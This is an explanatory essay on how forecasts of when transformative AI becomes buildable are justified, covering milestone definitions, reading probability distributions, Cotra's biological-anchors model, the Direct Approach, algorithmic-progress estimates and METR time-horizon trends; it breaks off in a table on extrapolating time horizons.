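# How forecasts of when transformative AI becomes buildable are justified

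## What these forecasts claim and what could support them

Transformative AI is AI that would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Researchers, companies and forecasting groups publish estimates of when it will arrive, usually as the probability that it will arrive by a given date. Governments and companies can use these estimates to decide how early to prepare. Estimates published in 2026 differ by decades.

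In November 2026, the forecasting group AI Futures Project published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, in which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that a Superhuman AI Researcher "will likely arrive at some point in 2027", assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Their forecast includes a capability, a date, a probability and a condition.

The capability is AI for which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI researchers. This test covers only AI research, not work such as nursing or plumbing, so getting from there to transformative AI takes a further argument. The date is any day in 2027. Lifland and colleagues give the probability only as "likely", which one reader may take for 55% and another for 90%. For a harder milestone, AI that could automate all white-collar work, they did give numbers, 35–65% before 2028. The condition matters because the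 forecast would be neither right nor wrong if governments imposed a pause in early 2027 and no such AI appeared. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause or a slower pace in the same post.

### Buildable, deployed, transformative

People who argue about when AI will "arrive" often have different events in mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it starts to measurably affect the economy or security. AI researchers mostly forecast when the capability will exist, while economists mostly forecast when the economy will change. A researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 may therefore both be right.

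The forecasts examined here mainly concern when AI becomes *buildable*, meaning technically possible and affordable for some actor to build, whether or not anyone does. This point comes slightly before the capability exists. Convergence Analysis' *Timelines to Transformative AI* uses a similar cutoff. It holds that transformative AI can arrive in a laboratory without transforming anything, because the transformation comes only with wide adoption.

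How long adoption takes is a separate dispute. Sarma and colleagues point to the electrification of American factories, where sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. They also note that software spreads much faster than electric motors (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months) and that capable AI might speed up its own deployment. Even once AI is in use, its economic effects depend on other factors. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, start from assumed paths of AI capability and need further assumptions, for instance about how displaced workers search for new jobs, to draw conclusions about growth or unemployment.

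The definition should include affordability because, with an unlimited budget, almost any capability might count as possible today by brute force, and the date would mean little. An AI that costs far more to run than the people it replaces would also leave most of the economy as it is. Forecasts set different cost limits. The question behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* allows a running cost of up to five times that of equivalent human labor, while the best-known survey of AI researchers requires machines to be cheaper than human workers.

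A hypothetical example shows how far apart these dates can be. Mara believes that known methods would produce an AI able to do any remote office job, given enough computing power for training. She expects the training cost to be $1 trillion in 2030 and to halve every year after that, and she thinks nobody will pay more than $125 billion for one training run. The cost reaches that limit in 2033, so for Mara this AI becomes buildable then. She allows four years for testing and for employers to reorganize their work, which puts wide deployment in 2037, and another five before economic growth looks like a new industrial revolution, in 2042. Asked for the date of transformative AI, she could truthfully answer 2033, 2037 or 2042. If she overlooked the spending limit, she might even say 2030. A law against using such systems would delay her 2037 and 2042 dates but not the 2033 one.

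A halt to research, however, would delay when transformative AI becomes buildable, because people have to do the preceding work first. This is why even forecasts of capability alone include conditions about slowdowns.

### The milestones and the units

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches or beats skilled people at most intellectual work. Each forecaster uses their own test for it, so a forecast date can't be compared with others unless its test is stated. The Forecasting Research Institute requires a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. A question on the forecasting platform Metaculus has different conditions, which Sarma and colleagues consider easier to meet than many common definitions.

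In the survey of AI researchers already mentioned, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues defined *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Every task" includes wiring a house, so HLMI is a stricter standard than the tests confined to desk work. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the same name in a survey older than this one, from October 2023, but for a weaker standard, that machines can do most professions at the level of a typical human.

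Grace and colleagues also asked about *full automation of labor*, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey dates for the two milestones are almost seventy years apart, even though the milestones sound nearly identical. In both questions, the surveyors told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. This instruction is easy to overlook. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labor as requiring deployment, though elsewhere they insist on distinguishing feasibility from adoption.

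None of these milestones is defined as transformative AI, but Convergence Analysis treats forecasts of AGI and HLMI as evidence about transformative AI because it expects the adoption of either to transform society. That is hard to dispute for HLMI but is an assumption for the weaker versions of AGI. A reader who rejects that assumption should expect transformative AI later than the forecast date for AGI.

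Many forecasts run on a few technical quantities. *Compute* is the quantity of calculation used to train or run an AI system, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on numbers with a decimal point. *Algorithmic progress* is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. *Effective compute* combines the two:

effective compute = compute × gain from algorithmic progress since a base year

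Suppose developers in 2028 need a quarter of the compute that the same capability took in 2026. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 2028 then counts as 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 terms. Multiplying by four assumes that better methods reduce the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. But some methods help large training runs more than small ones, so the result depends on the size of the runs used to measure that factor.

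### Reading a timeline

In this field, a *timeline* is a probability distribution over the date at which a stated capability arrives. Forecasters usually report it as percentiles. The 10th percentile is the year by which the forecaster sees a 10% chance that the milestone has arrived, the median is the year by which the chance is 50%, and the 90th percentile is the year by which it is 90%. For example, 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* gives the Metaculus forecast of February 2026 as a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. The other half of the probability lies after 2033, and these two figures don't show how far after.

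The median is the year by which the forecast's total probability reaches 50%, and it can differ from the most likely year. Suppose a forecaster gives 15% to 2027, 12% to 2028, 10% to 2029, 9% to 2030, 8% to 2031 and smaller shares to each year after that. The most likely single year is 2027, but the median is 2031. Lopsided distributions like this are common because an arrival can't come earlier than now but can come much later. They also cause misunderstandings. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published a detailed scenario set in their most likely year, and months later they added a note explaining that their medians had been somewhat later.

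Some of the probability may belong to no date at all. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is a good case to work through. In spring 2026 its median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. *If* it did, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. A headline of "AGI by 2050" drops the "if". Multiplying by 0.8 gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the date by which AGI is as likely as not moves to somewhere in the late 2050s. There is no 90th percentile before 2100. (The multiplication is approximate, because each figure is a median taken separately across the panel.)

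Answers to the panel's question are also partly forecasts of opinion, because the question asks whether more than half of the panelists will *agree* that AGI exists. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, objected to how the organizers reported an earlier question from the same panel. They had asked what share of panelists in 2030 would judge that AI progress had been "rapid", and then reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress. These are different quantities, since someone certain that 30% of panelists will choose "rapid" puts the chance of a majority for it at zero. The organizers corrected the wording.

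Timelines can also move without anyone changing their mind. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040, and 2030 passes without the milestone, the chance of seeing it by 2040 falls to (0.40 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or 25%. The median moves later because some of the early dates have been ruled out.

### What can justify a probability

A probability that AGI will arrive in the 2030s is a degree of belief, because AGI will arrive once or not at all and nobody can repeat the decade to count how often it does. Such a probability can still be better or worse supported, which readers can judge by checking the forecast's inputs, its reasoning and the forecaster's record on questions that resolve sooner.

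People can remeasure and correct inputs such as chip prices, spending on training runs or scores on a set of tasks. Reasoning is harder to check, because the weak point is often the link between a well-measured input and the milestone. For example, the AI Futures Project forecast the arrival of the *Automated Coder*, AI that a leading AI company would value so highly that it would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group had relied on measured *time horizons*, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. But in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that nobody knows what time horizon would amount to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would.

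Many forecasters have track records because they also predict things that resolve within a year or two. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the first year of their scenario with what happened. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* does the same for survey forecasts of that year's progress.

A forecaster's record can be checked for *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Testing calibration takes many questions whose outcomes are known. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful, because someone who answers every question with the long-run average can be perfectly calibrated without separating likely events from unlikely ones. Forecasting tournaments therefore tend to score overall accuracy,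 often with the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. *Superforecasters* are people with a top record of accuracy in such tournaments.

It is uncertain whether that skill carries over to transformative AI. Sarma and colleagues say Metaculus is well calibrated on well-specified, short-term questions, but warn that this does not guarantee the same for unprecedented events. The milestone itself will provide only one outcome to check forecasts against, though that is still some evidence. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and another gives it 10%. If AGI arrives by then, the result favors the first forecaster by five to one. If it does not, the result favors the second by only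 1.8 to one (0.9 against 0.5), so a missed early date discredits a bold forecaster less than critics tend to suppose.

Forecasters can also reason from the details of the case, called the *inside view*, or from a class of similar cases, called the *outside view*. To predict when a new tram line will open, a city can add up the time needed for permits, track and testing, or it can look up how long the last forty tram lines took. The inside view uses the particulars of the project but tends to miss delays that nobody thought of. The outside view includes those delays automatically, but someone has to choose the class. That choice is easy for trams but harder for AI, where it can determine the forecast. AI might belong with technologies that enthusiasts expected to remake the economy, most of which disappointed, or with the skills that computers mastered after years of steady, measured progress.

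In practice forecasters mix the two, and they also mix calculation with judgment. Convergence Analysis separates predictions taken directly from an explicit quantitative model from those a person makes after weighing models and other considerations. Lifland and colleagues publish both kinds side by side. Any difference between them comes from a judgment that is not in the model and needs its own justification.

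There are six main ways of supporting a forecast date. Some forecasters estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative system and work out when someone could afford it. Others extend a measured trend in what AI can do until it reaches the level they think a milestone requires. A newer group of models adds a feedback loop, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Survey organizers ask many experts or practiced forecasters for their probabilities and combine the answers. Many people rely on published estimates instead of building their own, which is *deference* when they adopt a probability because others hold it and not because they have assessed the reasons for it. Still others start from base rates, economic history and market prices, and judge how unusual the predicted change would be.

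## Estimate the computing power required and when it becomes affordable

AI models have become more capable largely because developers trained bigger models on more data, which takes more computing power (compute). If compute is also the main obstacle to transformative AI, when it can be built depends mostly on when somebody can afford enough compute. Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), written at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), is the most influential forecast made on that basis. It is usually called "biological anchors" because Cotra based the estimate of required compute on the human brain, the genome and evolution.

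Ajeya Cotra asked when enough compute to train one "transformative model" might become attainable, meaning a single model whose many copies would together be transformative. Training one giant model is a brute-force approach, and someone may find a cheaper one, so Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* treats her answer as a soft upper bound, a date by which transformative AI should be possible even if no one finds a faster route.

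### How a gap becomes a date

In this kind of model, the date arrives when

spending on one training run × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain since 2020 = FLOP required with 2020 methods

The left side is effective compute, with 2020 as the base year. Each of its three factors tends to grow by a roughly steady percentage, so it is easiest to count in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and add the growth rates:

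years to wait = gap in orders of magnitude ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

Suppose transformative AI requires ten orders of magnitude more computing power than developers can afford now. If effective compute grows by 0.35 orders of magnitude a year, or about 2.2-fold, the gap closes in about 29 years. If it grows tenfold a year, the gap closes in 10. At the slower rate, a thousandfold error in the estimated requirement moves the date by less than nine years, while using the faster growth rate instead moves it by about 19.

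### From the brain to a requirement

Nobody has trained a transformative model, so nobody has measured how much computation training one requires. Cotra used the human brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough, so she needed to know how much the brain performs.

To estimate the computing power needed to match the brain, she drew on work by a colleague, Joseph Carlsmith. For *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. The most direct is to count the signals that cross the brain's synapses (the connections between neurons), which number between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ each second. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Weighing all four methods, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to match the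 brain's performance, given the right software. A single high-end AI chip can already reach about that speed in low-precision arithmetic, so running a mind may not need much hardware. The larger expense is finding the right software, which machine learning developers do by training.

How much computation it took to "train" the brain depends on what counts as training. Cotra gave weight to six answers, her anchors:

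| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with the brain's speed and as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback within 10³ to 10⁶ seconds | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
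| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback within 10⁶ to 10⁹ seconds | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

The lifetime and evolution estimates are the simplest to calculate. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 32 years, or about 10⁹ seconds. Cotra's median is ten thousand times higher, partly because engineered devices are usually less efficient than natural ones, and partly because a low figure would have implied that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft II, had a substantial chance of being transformative, which it plainly wasn't. For evolution, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ creatures with neurons were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode worm.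 A total of 10⁴¹ FLOP over about 10¹⁶ seconds implies an average of about 10⁴ FLOP per second for each creature.

The three neural network anchors carry 65% of the weight, and they take only the size of the model from biology. The blogger Scott Alexander goes through the arithmetic in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. The future model uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per *subjective second*, the time it takes to process as much data as a person handles in one second (three or four words, when reading). At about 10 FLOP per parameter, it has 10¹⁵ parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model in 2020, had about 10¹¹. Experience with existing networks suggests how many training examples a model of that size needs, and the total comes to

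training compute ≈ H × 10³⁰ FLOP

where H is the *horizon length* in subjective seconds. In other words, the model goes through about 10¹⁴ examples, each lasting H seconds, at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

Horizon length is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change made the model better or worse. When a model is trained to predict the next word, this feedback is immediate, but when it is trained to run a company, the feedback might take months. Horizon length is different from the time horizon defined earlier, which is the length of task an AI can complete. The midpoints of Cotra's three ranges for horizon length are roughly half a minute, nine hours and a year, so the choice of range can change the computing power required by six orders of magnitude. Nobody could calculate horizon length or extrapolate it from data, and Cotra named it her largest source of uncertainty.

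Cotra treated the anchors as rival hypotheses and gave each a share of belief. Added up from the lowest anchor, these weights pass 50% within the medium-horizon range, at roughly 10³⁴ FLOP. In a review discussed in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, the economist David Roodman directed his main criticism at this "ecumenical" way of combining the anchors. If the anchors were measurements of one quantity, the standard method would be to give the more precise ones more weight, and the combined estimate would be narrower than any single one. But they disagree by thirteen orders of magnitude and can hardly be measuring the same thing, so Cotra's mixture seems the more honest choice, though it makes the median depend heavily on weights she chose by judgment.

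### When somebody could pay

Cotra then projected how affordable the required computation would become from 2025 to 2100. She assumed that the compute needed for a given result would halve every two to three years as methods improved, up to a limit that varied by anchor. The price of computation would halve about every two and a half years and level off after falling by a factor of a million. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, a ceiling she based on megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

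Those rates are about 0.12 orders of magnitude per year for algorithms, 0.12 for prices and 0.15 for spending, or 0.39 together. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train, 11.5 orders of magnitude below the medium-horizon anchor. Closing that gap at 0.39 orders of magnitude per year would take 29 years, until 2049. The full model, with its limits and its spread of requirements, gave a median of 2052, with an 8% chance before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

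These are probabilities that somebody *could afford* the training run. Cotra thought they were too high for early dates, because of possible obstacles such as regulation, and too low for late dates, because researchers would probably have found other methods by then.

Two years later, Cotra (2022) moved her median a decade earlier. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, she gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. She had lowered the bar for what would count as transformative and come to think that training with short horizons might be enough. AI had also progressed faster than she expected. Her new figures imply that if transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2040, it has only a 20% chance of arriving in the following ten years (0.10 ÷ 0.50). That makes sense for someone who thinks the current approach will either work fairly soon or run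 into serious trouble, but it is a stronger claim than the median suggests.

### A requirement without biology

In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed the Direct Approach, which uses *scaling laws* instead of the brain to estimate the compute required. Scaling laws are measured curves that show how a language model's prediction error, called *loss*, falls as developers train it with more compute. Loss falls toward a floor, because even a perfect model couldn't predict every word a person will write. The reducible loss is the distance above that floor, and it measures how much the model's writing still differs statistically from human writing.

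Barnett and Besiroglu converted that distance into a length of text. Imagine an ideal judge who reads a passage and has to decide whether a person or the model wrote it. Each token (a word or part of one) adds a little evidence, on average equal to the reducible loss. So

tokens the judge needs ≈ ln(odds required) ÷ reducible loss per token

The judge starts undecided and needs odds of nine to one to be 90% sure. The natural log of 9 is about 2.2, and dividing this by the reducible loss gives the number of tokens the judge needs. If the reducible loss is 0.01, that is about 220 tokens, or a long paragraph. If it is 0.0002, that is 11,000 tokens, about the length of a scientific paper. If an ideal judge can't tell a model's papers from a scientist's, the model can presumably write papers as well as a scientist. The forecaster therefore chooses a length that matches the work in question and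 uses the scaling law to calculate the required compute.

The compute estimate depends strongly on that length. If the reducible loss halves with every hundredfold increase in compute, going from 220 tokens to 11,000 takes over eleven orders of magnitude more compute. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore adjusted for human judges being much less discerning than ideal ones, which lowers the requirement. They presented the result as an upper bound, because a model might do a scientist's job without imitating a scientist's prose perfectly.

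Convergence Analysis points out that the Direct Approach and Cotra's model both assume that capability keeps rising with scale (the scaling hypothesis). The Direct Approach also assumes that the scaling curve holds far beyond the measured range and that the written record contains enough information about how the work gets done.

It also ties capability to loss, but data that AI companies released in late 2026 show that the two are now only loosely related. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, published Anthropic's loss curve and discussed OpenAI's. The figures here come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of the post by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss (0.904, 0.904 and 0.902) but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on a broad capability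 index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137.

The difference comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for solving problems and isn't reflected in the loss figure. An upper bound can still hold, because the extra training only makes a model better than one would expect from its loss. But a date estimated from the loss curve is likely to be too late.

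### Whether the brain is evidence at all

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole method in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He objected mainly that brains and machines use computation too differently for one to indicate how much the other needs. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would infer that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Two systems' equal use of a resource is informative only if both turn it into results at a similar rate, and a forecaster would have to know how the future AI works to know that rate.

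This objection counts heavily against the lifetime and evolution anchors, which convert biological computation directly into a requirement for machines. It applies less to the neural network anchors, because their estimates of training computation come from the observed behavior of artificial networks. But it still applies to their estimates of network size, which are based on the brain.

Yudkowsky also expected new methods to make the calculation obsolete. According to Alexander's 2026 retrospective in Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Yudkowsky had in mind something like the change between 1900, when nobody could build an airplane, and 1920, when people could. A steady improvement in efficiency doesn't describe that change well. And if the existing approach would succeed only in the 2050s, researchers would have three decades to find a better one. On either argument,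 the date should be earlier than Cotra's.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, replied to the report's skeptics, without naming Yudkowsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He granted most of their points. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build transformative AI by brute-force training on very long tasks, and he agreed that compute was probably not the only obstacle. Unlike a climate model, which tries to include every major influence on temperature, Cotra's model leaves out factors that are almost certain to matter, so it can't identify the most likely year.

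Karnofsky argued that such an estimate can show which probabilities would be hard to defend. On Cotra's projections, developers could afford by 2060 to train models ten times the size of a human brain on tasks that take huge amounts of computation per attempt. By 2100 they could afford as much computation as all animals in history have performed. Given the compute affordable by 2060 and the decades available to solve the other problems, Karnofsky would be at least mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then. He put the chance at 50% and could sympathize with anything from 25% to 75%. For 2036 he gave at least 10% and had little sympathy for anyone above 50%.

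This argument is stronger against late dates than early ones. Abundant compute is a reason to doubt that transformative AI will take until 2100, even if brains and machines compute very differently, because the argument requires only enough compute, not an exact figure. But Karnofsky can rule out early dates only if the large training runs are necessary, which Yudkowsky denied. Many forecasters had also abandoned the limit of a 50% chance by 2036 by the time 2026 arrived.

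### Which input was wrong

Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks Cotra got most of the hard parts right. As she expected, AI improved mostly through larger training runs and steady gains in efficiency, and her projections for spending and the price of computation were close to what happened. Her anchors seem strange, but the high and low ones roughly cancel out, so removing all of them except a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast date.

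The forecast failed because its growth rate was too low. In 2025 John Crox compared Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 with the inputs to Cotra's model and to a successor by Tom Davidson, which adds the effect of AI speeding up AI research. Cotra and Davidson had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual gain was about 200%, or threefold. Alexander estimates that they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, while it actually grew 10.7-fold. (Cotra expected faster growth before 2025 than the long-run rates given above.) On a logarithmic scale, the error about algorithms accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between expected and actual growth in effective compute.

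Cotra based her estimate of how fast the compute requirement falls mainly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019. They found that matching the 2012 model's performance took 44 times less compute in 2019, which means the requirement halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving time of two or three years because she thought researchers improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than they would on something as broad as transformative AI.

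Cotra's adjustment went in the wrong direction, but it explains only about a third of the error, since a 16-month halving time is still a 68% gain per year. The rest came from the choice of task, image recognition at the 2012 standard, which had become easy. Later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the simple improvements, and hard ones. Cotra had warned readers that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

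Crox's correction moved the median of Davidson's model from 2043 to 2030. The same correction would move the rough version of Cotra's model from 2049 to 2031, because 11.5 orders of magnitude at 1.03 a year take about 11 years.

Alexander notes that 2030 matches what forecasters currently tend to expect, but this is only agreement between forecasts, and no event has yet tested the estimate of how much computing power is required. The short-horizon anchor is about how quickly a model gets feedback in training, not how long its tasks last. Alexander treats it as being about task length when he argues that progress since 2020 has ruled it out, because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and are still not AGI. Models that learned mostly by predicting the next word can now complete hours of work, which is, if anything, evidence that training with quick feedback can produce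 substantial abilities.

Some of Cotra's early critics had seen the weak point. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that an elaborate model was resting on one or two parameters. He mainly had in mind the continued fall in chip prices, which turned out fine, but he also mentioned that the algorithmic forecast came from a single paper. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. He also objected that she had entered the key growth rates as single numbers instead of ranges, which made the model overconfident. That seems the most useful of the criticisms. With a range that included threefold yearly gains, the model would have given dates around 2030 much more than 8%, without anyone needing to know which rate was right. (The broader charge that a modeler can choose parameters to get any date applies to other methods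 as well.)

### Algorithmic progress since then

Newer estimates are higher still. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) places models on a single capability scale, even when they were evaluated on different benchmarks, and estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level falls about sixfold a year.

The choice of rate now decides how much of Cotra's distance developers have already covered. Our World in Data, drawing on Epoch AI's database, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the highest estimated training compute of any model, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Six years of algorithmic gains convert that into 2020 terms as follows:

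| Yearly algorithmic gain | GPT-6 Astra's training compute in 2020 terms |
|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (Cotra's assumption) | 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 3-fold (the figure in Alexander's retrospective) | 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 4 × 10³¹ FLOP |

At Cotra's rate, the largest known training run hasn't reached even the lifetime anchor. At the highest rate, it passed that anchor long ago, is close to the short-horizon one, and is less than three orders of magnitude below the medium-horizon one. But even large revisions change the rough date little, because effective compute grows so fast. Raising the rate from threefold to sixfold brings the date forward by only about two years, from 2031 to 2029.

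Anthropic's disclosures support the same conclusion. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has contributed most to the growth of model capabilities in recent years, and that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. He thought a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in a single run. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that training compute is less closely tied to the pace of frontier progress than outsiders expect.

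The word "most" allows for exceptions, and a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) noted that the statement is compatible with the largest Claude models having used more. McCandlish also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so its figures may not be typical. Even so, an outsider who estimated the timing of Anthropic's progress from the size of its training runs would have been badly wrong.

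Much of compute's effect comes before the final training run. Kaplan called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers use it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45. In this model, doubling the compute for experiments with the same researchers speeds up progress by about 37%.

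Algorithmic progress also depends on compute because some methods help large training runs most. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that saves 10% at 10²⁰ FLOP and makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Cotra's relation multiplies algorithmic gain by compute as if they grew independently, but if spending on compute stalls, algorithmic progress will probably slow too.

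Spending can't keep growing at its present pace for long. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. Cotra's ceiling for one training run, 1% of the largest economy, is now roughly $300 billion. Anthropic's total covers much more than training, but if it kept growing fourfold a year, it would pass that ceiling in about a year and a half. A forecaster who predicts a date in the late 2020s can therefore rely on the recent growth rate, but one who expects a much larger computing requirement has to explain what will replace the growth in spending.

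Algorithmic progress is the most important input and the hardest to measure separately. Analysts know chip prices and budgets fairly well, but they infer algorithmic progress from how capable models are for the compute they used. Gains from better data or a new kind of reinforcement learning therefore count as algorithmic progress, and effective compute partly restates measured capability. The original model from the AI Futures Project ties the two even more closely. It also has effective compute rising to a required level, but Lifland and colleagues set that level from the time horizons of existing models, without reference to the brain.

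## Extend the measured trend in what AI can do

Forecasters who extend a trend in AI's abilities don't need to know how much compute transformative AI takes. Many extend the time horizon, a measure introduced in March 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project has called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

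Ordinary benchmarks are poor for tracking long-term trends because the best models soon score close to 100%, and after that their scores no longer show which is better. A time horizon has no upper limit, and it is measured in human working time, a unit that applies equally to GPT-2 in 2019 and to the models of 2026. Horizons have risen in a fairly straight line on a logarithmic scale, and lately faster, even though developers changed their training methods several times. Anyone who expects much slower progress next year has to explain why the trend would break then.

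### From timed tasks to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. One nine-minute task involves fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task involves writing custom graphics-chip code to make a trading simulator run much faster. Professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks, and a task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves.

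Each AI model then attempted every task about eight times, and a program scored each attempt as a success or a failure. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, so Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, which slopes down in an S shape from near 100% to near zero:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives an 80% probability of success.

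Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the leading model, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Those two figures imply a β of about 1, so the curve gives the model an 11% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

A horizon measures task length by how long people take, and models usually finish several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each one. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

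Kwa and colleagues plotted horizons against release dates and found that they doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, from 2019 to early 2025 (95% confidence interval: 171 to 249 days). Using only models from 2023 onward and leaving out the shortest tasks, they got 191 days, so the result didn't depend on the oldest models. The six most recent models suggested a faster pace, but six points were too few to be sure.

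The faster pace continued. METR's January revision, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), with 228 tasks, put the doubling time at 196 days for the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Part of the speedup came from the change in tasks, since the old set had given 165 days for the period since 2023. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling about every 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from 59 minutes in March 2025, it would have reached only about seven hours by then.

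### From 27 hours to a work-month and a work-year

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 6.2 times 27 hours. That takes 2.6 doublings, because 2^2.6 is about 6.2. Multiplying by the doubling time gives the wait, counted here from November 2026:

| Target length | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
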